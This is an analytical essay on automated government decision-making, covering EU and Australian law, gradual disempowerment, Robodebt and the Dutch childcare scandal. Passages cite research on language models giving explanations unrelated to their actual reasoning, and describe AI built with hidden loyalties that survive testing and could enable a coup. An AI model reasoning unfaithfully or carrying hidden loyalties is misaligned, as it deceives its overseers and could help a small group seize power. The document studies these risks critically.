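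Predictions by officials have most of the same problems. A caseworker's hunch about a tenant is also a forecast that the tenant cannot contest, and it is probably less accurate than an AI system's if caseworkers resemble most bail judges. If the only choice is between two forecasters, the authority should use the more accurate one and this argument fails. But an authority can often avoid forecasting. The council could offer a caseworker to every tenant who is already a month behind, which the tenant can check, and Kentucky released people automatically according to the offence. The argument is therefore a stronger case for governments making fewer predictions than for having people make them.

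The argument also covers fewer systems than its supporters sometimes suggest. The council's original screen estimates whether an application is faulty now, so the limits on forecasting hardly apply. An officer can check the application, and the tenant can contest the finding with a payslip. The argument doesn't apply at all to programs that follow written rules.

### Lines that governments have drawn

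The best-known legal limit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A company relying on consent or a contract must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

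In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considerably strengthened the rule by reading Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody has objected. It also found that a credit score can itself be the decision. Otherwise, a refused borrower would have had to ask for reasons from a bank that didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to public bodies, because a government can usually get a law passed. For them, Article 22 mainly ensures that a legislature has approved the automation. Germany's administrative procedure law is stricter. It allows fully automated decisions only if a law permits them and they involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 its Parliament replaced it with a rule that allows most automated decisions if people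 can contest them and obtain human intervention.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright. One is scoring people on their social behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Another is predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts connected with a crime. This rule is close to the validity argument because it bans the forecast but allows AI to help check an assessment based on facts. But it adds no safeguard for forecasts made by people, and an officer may still suspect someone on instinct.

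In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three arguments apply to that decision, because nobody could contest it afterwards, it is clearly a moral choice, and there are almost no past cases from which a machine could learn. The US Congress wrote a similar policy into that year's defence act. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

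The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither country can verify that the other is keeping to it. It also leaves open how much a machine may do before the leader decides. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning, using options the system ranked, formally controls the decision but has little means of questioning the warning or the ranking.

### Australia's disability insurance law

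Australia has moved in the opposite direction from Germany. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A new law lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly permitted this.

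The bill is now in force as an Act. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The disability newsletter abilityNEWS (2026) reports that it received assent on 20 August. The automation rules took effect on the seventh day after assent.

The first uses are more modest than the definition suggests. The agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so even checking a date counts as an evaluative determination. Of the four provisions the Act lists for automation, three concern claims and price limits, and the fourth is for sorting supports into groups in older plans. The agency processes about 660,000 claims a day, too many for officers to read.

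For each evaluative determination, the chief executive must also write a standard operating procedure in the form of a decision tree. It sets out the circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no, and sends every other case to a person. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to recognise. For example, a program could approve a cheap mobility aid that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. According to the memorandum, truly discretionary cases remain with people.

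The program does no weighing of its own, because the chief executive has exercised the discretion in advance for everyone who fits a given description. But discretion exists largely for people who fit the description and have an unusual reason to be treated differently. If the decision tree has no branch for that reason, the program won't take the reason into account or refer the case to anyone.

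Brennan and colleagues would therefore generally ban automating discretion, but allow it where the result clearly benefits the person. A program could approve the mobility aid but not refuse it. This is a sensible compromise for individual claims, although automatic approvals can waste public money. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) went further, proposing an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making.

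Critics have more reason to worry about what the minister may add. The minister may open any other provision of the NDIS Act to automation through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. For evaluative determinations, the minister need only be satisfied that automation is appropriate. The agency is considering automated checks of age and residence. The memorandum leaves open how far computers will be used to set budgets under the new planning system. UTS warns that the law could let a program decide what support someone needs.

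Wrong decisions may also be hard to correct. Under the Act's special power, only the chief executive can replace an automated decision with a new one, and the chief executive may not delegate that power. The government presents this as strong accountability, while Brennan and colleagues expect a backlog in one office. Existing rights of appeal remain, but a decision stays valid even if the agency failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program acted lawfully, or failed to tell the person that a computer had made the decision. Courts can still review such a decision.

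A participant's assessor may have little power even where the agency considers the process human. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that assessors using a new tool, I-CAN, will interview participants but won't be able to change the funding plan it generates, only request another assessment with different inputs. Under the SCHUFA court's reasoning, the tool would seem to be the decision-maker.

### Limits borrowed from administrative law

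Legislatures have long delegated power to expert agencies that they cannot fully supervise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to the American rules for this as a middle course between refusing to use AI and handing decisions over without limits. Four of them bear on the choice of what to keep with people:

- **A clear guiding principle.** For an AI system, the counterpart of the "intelligible principle" that Congress must give an agency would be a defined task and purpose.
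- **Explicit authority for major questions.** An agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great significance. Caputo suggests that people might have to design some things themselves or closely direct the AI that does, such as rules for autonomous weapons.
- **Reasons.** Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if they cannot judge the science.
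- **Public comment.** Agencies must hear from affected people, who often know things that the experts don't.

Caputo writes about delegating the governance of AI itself. His examples are setting the level of risk that triggers a full safety evaluation, allocating a company's safety testers, and rationing computing power among users. He calls the analysis preliminary and says that administrative law does not fit many problems in AI governance.

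Much of this is already law for government benefits, so it doesn't need an analogy. An American agency must follow its statute and respect due process whether a clerk or a program handles the file. The analogy applies when the agency in turn delegates to the program, and it fits better in some respects than in others.

A guiding principle that is clear enough for an agency may be far too vague for a machine. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle only in 1935, and in 2025, as Caputo recounts in his later article, it declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine. Congress can give vague instructions partly because officials share legal training and can ask what it meant. The major questions rule concerns matters of national importance, so it would never cover a refusal that makes one tenant lose her home. An authority would therefore need its own list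 of decisions to keep with people, based on how badly a decision can hurt one person.

Giving reasons may be the hardest task to transfer to an AI system. A court can compare an agency's explanation with its records and the testimony of its staff. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports a test in which models saw sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models often chose A on the next question too, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's workings will eventually give better assurance about its reasons than anyone has about an official's. Until then, an agency needs to check a model's reasons against the evidence and have an official adopt them as the agency's own.

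The Australian law meets these conditions to different degrees. Its decision trees are much more precise than an intelligible principle. Parliament named the first four provisions itself but let the minister choose the rest. The chief executive must publish each proposed procedure seven days before making it, but the memorandum describes no duty to invite or answer comments. The automation rules don't require reasons, only that any notice a participant would have received anyway must say that a computer made the decision. Under the Senate's last amendments, listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), when the agency decides to recover a debt, it must explain how and why, after giving the participant 28 days to respond. The automation rules give no equivalent right to a participant whose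 claim a program rejects.

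## The case that many handovers add up to a loss of human control

Officials could carefully assess each provision of Australia's disability law that the minister opens to automation and still learn little about the provisions' combined effect. People who take the fourth position think the greatest danger comes from that combined effect.

Suppose a tribunal buys software that proposes rulings on housing benefit appeals. The tribunal's assessors consider this safe because a council officer has already examined every claim. Two years later, the council lets its screening software refuse claims without an officer. The council's assessors consider this safe because tenants can appeal to the tribunal. Both assessments were accurate at the time, but now a tenant may lose her claim and her appeal without anyone having studied her file. A government that adopts AI agents widely, as the United Arab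 Emirates plans to, could create many such gaps at once.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that current law has a similar weakness, because the EU's AI Act and other risk-based rules focus on particular uses of AI and leave the concentration of power comparatively underexamined.

### Dubarle's governing machine

The worry is almost as old as the computer. In December 1948, the newspaper Le Monde published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, which the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner" (governing machine) that would collect information about matters such as production and markets and predict how people would respond to each measure the state could take. The state would become the best-informed player in every field. Everyone else could cooperate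 with its plan or face ruin, without the state needing to use violence.

He thought the machine was still some way off, because people change the rules of social life as they go along. Opinion polls had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. He wrote that predictions would be stable only if most people did not understand the game or willingly left it to a few leaders.

The article appeared only weeks after the book it discussed, *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (Triclot, 2010, *La machine à gouverner*). Wiener replied a few years later that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a person or group would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would come to govern as mechanically as machines.

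By 1980, France had 120,000 automated files on its citizens and was adding another 120,000 every year, according to a Le Monde article by Lucien Kalfon in the same reprint. Kalfon wrote that each office knew one side of a person, but connecting the files would produce a complete portrait. Someone assessing a single file would have missed what the files could reveal together.

### Why states look after people

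*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to advanced AI. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a state that could do without its population.

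A state needs people's work, which gives it a reason to fund schools and gives workers leverage when they strike. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, the state would gain less from funding schools, and strikes would put little pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a long fall in that share would be a warning that this was happening.

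The state also needs taxes. A government that relies on taxes on wages loses money when its people can't earn, while one that taxes the profits of AI companies could do well even if most people were out of work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second kind of government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and have less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

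Even collecting taxes depends on most people complying without force, so governments need some public consent. Better surveillance could let a government predict protests and stop them before they grow, which would make consent less necessary.

Finally, a state needs officials, police and soldiers to obey its orders. These people sometimes refuse an order or soften it, as Polish clerks did when they adjusted unemployed people's profiles. When software applies a harsh rule to every tenant, no clerk can refuse or soften it.

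Many handovers can add up to a loss of human control without anyone wanting that result. A ministry automates to save money, a government does so to keep up with rival states, and a ruler may prefer staff who don't build power bases of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automating to be replaced by those who do it.

### How one change leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one moves the problem from one part to the other. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their food and rent, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

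Influence can also pass from one area to another in harmful ways. Companies that profit from replacing staff with AI can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI systems may find it natural that AI systems also govern them, and so object less to the next handover. A government could regulate what those systems tell people, but that would give it more control over what its own voters believe.

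Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

The result could be comfortable for a long time, with less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. In the worst case, people would eventually be unable to secure basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not prevent this, because every system could do its own job correctly while the overall outcome drifted away from what people want. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

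### Machines that don't refuse orders

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a separate argument that is closer to Wiener's fear. Anyone who tries to seize a country needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch took Berlin but gave up within days, after a general strike and the refusal of officials to carry out their orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. A small group with enough capable and obedient machines would not need that cooperation.

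The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes into government systems. Or a few people could keep exclusive control of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The remedies include training systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems more widely.

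Such a coup could happen quickly and depend on a handful of military systems, so it is a different risk from gradual disempowerment. But civilian handovers would make it easier. The officials of 1920 could bring the ministries to a halt, whereas automated payment and tax systems might keep working for whoever held the passwords.

But human refusal is an unreliable check. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and sent the army in anyway. A machine that always refused clearly illegal orders might sometimes be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. However, its designers would have to decide what counts as clearly illegal, and a machine that could overrule a lawful government would itself hold power over people. Having the machine refuse a few plainly illegal orders, such as an order to stop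 an election, is easier to defend than letting it judge the legality of every order.

### Which links have evidence

Political scientists have studied the tax argument most, because oil gives some governments an income that depends little on their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that, across 113 countries, oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil hindered moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

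If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. A country that rents its AI from foreign firms may collect little tax from them, so its government would not become independent of its people the way an oil state's government can. The research also offers more evidence about dictatorships that survive than about democracies that collapse. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. On the other hand, oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, so their history can't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

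The argument about work and schools has weaker support. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which traces many early public school systems to rulers who wanted an obedient population after violent unrest. These rulers depended on their people and used schools to control them, so a state's dependence on its people can lead to coercion as well as care. A state that no longer depended on its people would lose some of its reasons for both.

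Cases like Berlin and Seoul show that refusal can stop a seizure of power, but not how often it does. The remaining steps in the argument are conjecture. Nobody knows whether AI will replace nearly all human work, whether the state's needs will weaken together, or whether people would be unable to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives. They also quote the researcher Andrew Critch's personal judgement that there is a 50% chance humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction.

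### Voters, protesters and citizens' own AI

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. He expects movements and counter-movements, change at different speeds in different countries, and sudden reversals. A small example from Poland supports his view. The government stopped scoring unemployed people in 2019 after a constitutional ruling against it.

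Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that pressure in one part of society spreads to the parts people would use to resist. This describes how resistance might fail but doesn't show that it will. Jedlička does not promise a good outcome, since he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval. His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a society can fight over a technology and still end up with less control of it.

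Another reply is that voters would keep their legal power however little they earned. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. This counts strongly against the idea that states look after only the people whose work they need. But a vote has an effect only if someone can carry out the result. Suppose a new council wins an election on a promise to switch off the benefits screen, and then finds that nobody left on the staff can assess a claim. It could keep its promise only by stopping the payments, so it would be very reluctant to use the legal power it still had.

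AI that works for citizens could also strengthen them. A tenant's AI assistant could find an error in the council's calculation and write her appeal in minutes, and a tenants' group could use AI to compare thousands of refusals. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that argue for people's interests among the possible remedies. How much tenants gain depends on how well the council can respond. If it can answer 10,000 machine-written appeals as easily as tenants can send them, neither side gains much, and the council still holds the data.

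*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, describes how teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflects what the people in them value. A tenant who submits whatever her AI assistant drafts might win her appeal without making the argument that mattered to her.

### Attempts to model the process

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart that runs from widespread AI use, through job losses, to people who can't afford to live. The flowchart covers the economic route, but a government could lose control of its own decisions even if no one lost their job.

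*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) focuses on institutions. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions cut it back. People then lose the skill to decide, and without it they can't challenge the systems. The last step is overstated, because a government can train new staff and a court can hear outside experts. The sequence is still useful because it suggests that a loss of skills would be visible before people lost their rights.

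*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0, meaning no meaningful agency, to 1, meaning strong and effective influence. A score describes a single moment, so a low one means permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A council that could rebuild its staff in a year is therefore much better off than one with the same score and nobody left to teach the work. According to the paper, assessors must make value judgements about which forms of influence count, and the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.6 could describe a country where everyone has a moderate say or one where a few people have nearly all of it.

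A single score also hides differences in what people have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms from Bales (2024): AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. For example, a council whose officers can no longer do their work has a different problem from one whose officers are competent but have no say in decisions.

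Gradual disempowerment has no settled definition, even within the single field of military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it in military systems. The paper suggests that researchers might then detect the process before its worst effects occur by tracking it over time, as they do in long-running studies.

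### What an assessment would have to record

One practical measure of human control is the share of decisions that officials could still make without AI. Suppose three departments each make 1,000 decisions a month, and each tells its assessors that ten trained officers could take over if its AI system failed. An officer can make 60 decisions a month unaided, so each department reports that it could still make 600, or 60%. But if all three are counting on the same ten officers and their systems fail together, the government could make only 600 of its 3,000 decisions, or 20%. The systems would fail together if they all ran on one company's model and that model failed.

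A list of trained staff will overstate what they can do if they haven't practised for years. The government could give officers a random set of real files once a year, without the machine's output, and compare their speed and accuracy with the baseline from before the handover. It would also need records that no assessment of a single system contains:

| What to record across government | How to find out | What it would catch |
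|---|---|---|
| Decisions officials could take unaided | Yearly exercises, counting each officer once | Several departments relying on the same few people |
| Safeguards that depend on people elsewhere | Check every year that those people still do the work | A tribunal and a council each relying on the other |
| People who must cooperate with an order | Trace an order, such as stopping all payments in one district, from the minister to the bank | A small group able to act without officials |
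| Shared models and suppliers | A central register | One fault or hidden loyalty affecting many services |
| Systems changed or ended after objections | Count them, and time how long each change took | Courts, elections and complaints losing their effect |
| Sources of government income | Budget figures for taxes on wages and on AI profits | A state that depends less on its people's earnings |

Totals can mislead if they treat all decisions alike. Automating the Australian disability agency's daily claims would dominate any national count, while a system that chose whom to arrest would barely change it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish economic, epistemic (knowledge-related), narrative, authoritative and physical power. A government could sort its systems by type of power and report each group separately.

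Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how large a part AI plays in making policy, and tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can understand it. Complexity is a poor measure by itself because tax law was hard to read long before AI, so officials would need figures from earlier decades for comparison.

Choosing the figure that should stop the next handover is much harder. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until they do, a government could base a limit on a practical need, such as keeping enough officers to pay every urgent claim during a month-long system failure. An office outside the departments would have to enforce the limit, because a department that met it by counting staff shared with other departments would have no reason to look further.

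The record of changed and abandoned systems could also help settle the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues. If people still get harmful systems withdrawn about as often and as quickly as before, the resistance Jedlička expects is working. If withdrawals become rarer and slower while complaints stay as frequent, people are probably losing influence, even if every new system passed its own assessment.

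## Could the harm have been seen beforehand?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their income, ran for about four years before the government withdrew it. By then it had taken money from nearly 400,000 people. Withdrawing it sooner would have spared some of them, but finding the fault before the scheme began would have been far better.

The lesson a government should draw from such a failure depends on whether anyone knew about the fault, or could have found it, before deployment. If officials knew about it and went ahead, more testing would have added little, and somebody outside the project needed the power to stop it. If nobody looked, a proper assessment might have prevented the harm. If the fault appeared only once the system handled current cases, the sponsors needed to run a small pilot and be willing to end it. Robodebt, the Dutch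 childcare benefits scandal, Australia's aged-care assessment tool and a careful trial in Amsterdam together provide examples of all three situations.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office usually knows only what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a full year. Robodebt compared the tax office's figures with what recipients had reported. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services (DHS) developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in the 2015 budget. The scheme began as a pilot that year and looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. If recipients did not supply details of their pay, DHS spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights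 and recalculated their benefit.

A simplified example shows how averaging income over a year can create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports earning nothing, and receives A$600 each time. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. The department averages this over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, she should have received only A$200 each time, so the department bills her A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

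Averaging creates the false debt by moving wages from fortnights when she wasn't claiming to fortnights when she was. Students with summer jobs and seasonal workers would have the same problem. To clear herself, the woman might need payslips from an employer she left five years ago.

Anyone could have worked through such an example by hand. DHS could have estimated how often averaging produced false debts by applying it to a few hundred old cases in which officers had already collected payslips. A pilot would reveal the problem only if its managers checked whether people owed the money, because a false debt that someone pays looks like a saving. The royal commission heard that DHS never explicitly questioned income averaging, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

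Government lawyers advised in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". DHS had outlined the main features of the scheme in a June minute that did not identify legislation as an obstacle, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In October it shared the idea with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which asked for the legal advice. SBS reports that DSS did not pass the advice on.

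DHS still knew that DSS thought the law would have to change. The blog North Coast Voices quotes the commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, also knew this. Yet the proposal prepared for cabinet reversed that legal position without explanation. Requiring legal objections to go to cabinet with the proposal might have prevented more harm than any test of the software.

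Investigators disagree about whether Morrison should have noticed the reversal. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which reported on them in March 2026. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly criticises her decision, reports her view that he could rely on his officials' advice. If she is right, a minister can propose an unlawful scheme in good faith because officials left out a warning.

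Warnings after the launch did not stop the scheme either. The public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision applied only to that case, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

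The scheme ended in November 2019, a week after Victoria Legal Aid took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court. In a later settlement, the government repaid more than A$751 million, about A$1,900 per person, and added A$112 million in compensation. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

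### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays much of working parents' childcare costs in advance and may later check whether they were entitled to the money. Its tax administration used an algorithm to pick out risky claims. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The scandal left families in debt and led the government to resign in 2021.

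The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the algorithm treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The tax administration also kept a register of suspected fraud. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the register held entries on people's nationality, their "non-western appearance" and their donations to mosques. Besides using the algorithm, officials investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, often without evidence against the individual parent.

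A wrong flag need not ruin anyone if an officer corrects it within a week. These flags did so much harm because of how the tax administration and the courts interpreted the law on repayment. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare cost €11,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and the mother could document only €800 of the €1,000 she had paid herself. A proportionate reduction would have cost her about €180. Under the strict reading, she had to repay the full €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused her a payment plan that took account of her income.

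The damage happened after the algorithm flagged a parent, so testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed it. Analysts could have found it by tracing one wrong flag through every later step, as in the hazard analysis of the council's housing screen. They would have asked what happened if a parent had lost a receipt, and whether she could still feed her children while she appealed. Counting flagged parents by nationality would have exposed the unequal treatment, using only the administration's own files.

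Politicians had little wish to ask whether strict enforcement could cause harm. In 2013, parliament demanded tougher action against fraud after news that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits for people who did not live in the country. Merton used the term "immediacy of interests" for cases like this, in which people want a result so much that they don't consider its other effects. In 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax administration wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, did not abandon the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

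Van Schie and colleagues argue that an assessor could find much of this kind of bias before launch by examining a system's categories. Their main example is a fraud-detection algorithm that Rotterdam began using in 2018. It used 315 variables, including enrolment in language courses, neighbourhood, partner history and several facts about motherhood. Someone familiar with the history of Dutch welfare policy could have seen that such variables would pick out migrant mothers. Journalists later tested the model and found that a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among its highest-risk profiles.

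Dutch police did remove one such category, the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background, from a system that predicts where crime will happen. They used it during testing but took it out before the national launch in 2017. Van Schie and colleagues point out that the system still learned from past police reports, which reflect officers' biases. Examining categories is therefore an easy first check, but it can't show how a model will combine the remaining data.

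### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people receive at home. An assessor visits the person and records the answers to a long set of questions. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The assessor cannot change either result, even if it seems clinically wrong.

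Officially, a human assessment delegate still makes the classification decision under criteria in the rules, according to Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) notes released under freedom of information. A delegate who must approve whatever the algorithm returns has less power than the Polish job-centre clerks, who could overrule their computer but seldom did.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended this as fair in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). He said that a human always does the clinical assessment and that the rules have to apply equally to everyone. His argument has some force. Money for aged care is limited, and if assessors could raise people's scores, a person's funding might depend on which assessor came to the house, much as an asylum applicant's chances in Miami depended on the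 judge. But the fairness of applying one formula to everyone depends on how good the formula is. Two people with the same answers may have very different illnesses, and an assessor who notices this can't act on it.

The ban on overriding was deliberate. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials dated the decision to the months before the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the launch. The aged-care news site HelloCare (2026) reports that earlier departmental guidance had promised assessors an override, and that officials removed it without consulting care providers or consumer groups.

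Parliament had little chance to notice the ban. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) said he had found it on page 37 of a user guide. He sits on the Senate's scrutiny committee, but the Aged Care Rules that came before it did not mention the ban. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that released emails show the department warned Rae three days before the launch. If that is true, it was too late to redesign the system, but the launch could still have been delayed.

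Officials knew less about what the algorithm would do. The department said that 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. However, HelloCare reports that the department never trialled the algorithm in its final form. Testing whether people understand the questions does not show how the algorithm turns their answers into a level of care.

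The department could have run a better test by applying the final algorithm to a random thousand of the 2024–25 assessments and asking experienced assessors, who had not seen the results, to grade the same people. Large disagreements would have shown which cases to investigate, without affecting anyone's care. Keeping the override would also have helped, because each use would have recorded a case where a trained assessor thought the algorithm was wrong.

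Without that record, the main sign of trouble has been people's requests for a review. The Nationals (2026), an opposition party, cited 414 requests between 1 November and 23 January, of which officials had resolved two. By mid-June HelloCare counted 989, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year, a roughly ninefold rise in the monthly rate.

The 989 requests are not proven errors, and they are few if the department continued to carry out roughly 200,000 assessments a year. Some people may also be too ill to dispute a wrong result. The provider association Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). These cases were worth investigating, but providers collected them from people with complaints, so they can't be used to estimate an error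 rate.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box", as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. The trials and consultations the department cited covered earlier versions and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on explaining automated decisions to the public and on having a body monitor and audit them.

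Some of his criticism concerned basic administration. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. Officials also did not check whether every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

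Anderson did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, and almost a year after the launch, nobody had published how often it was wrong. A comparison on old files could have addressed that question before the launch.

By then the Senate had tried to restore the override. On 2 July it passed a bill sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite. This resembles the proposal by Brennan and colleagues that a program may grant a benefit but not refuse one. HelloCare (2026) reported before the vote that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a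 new assessment.

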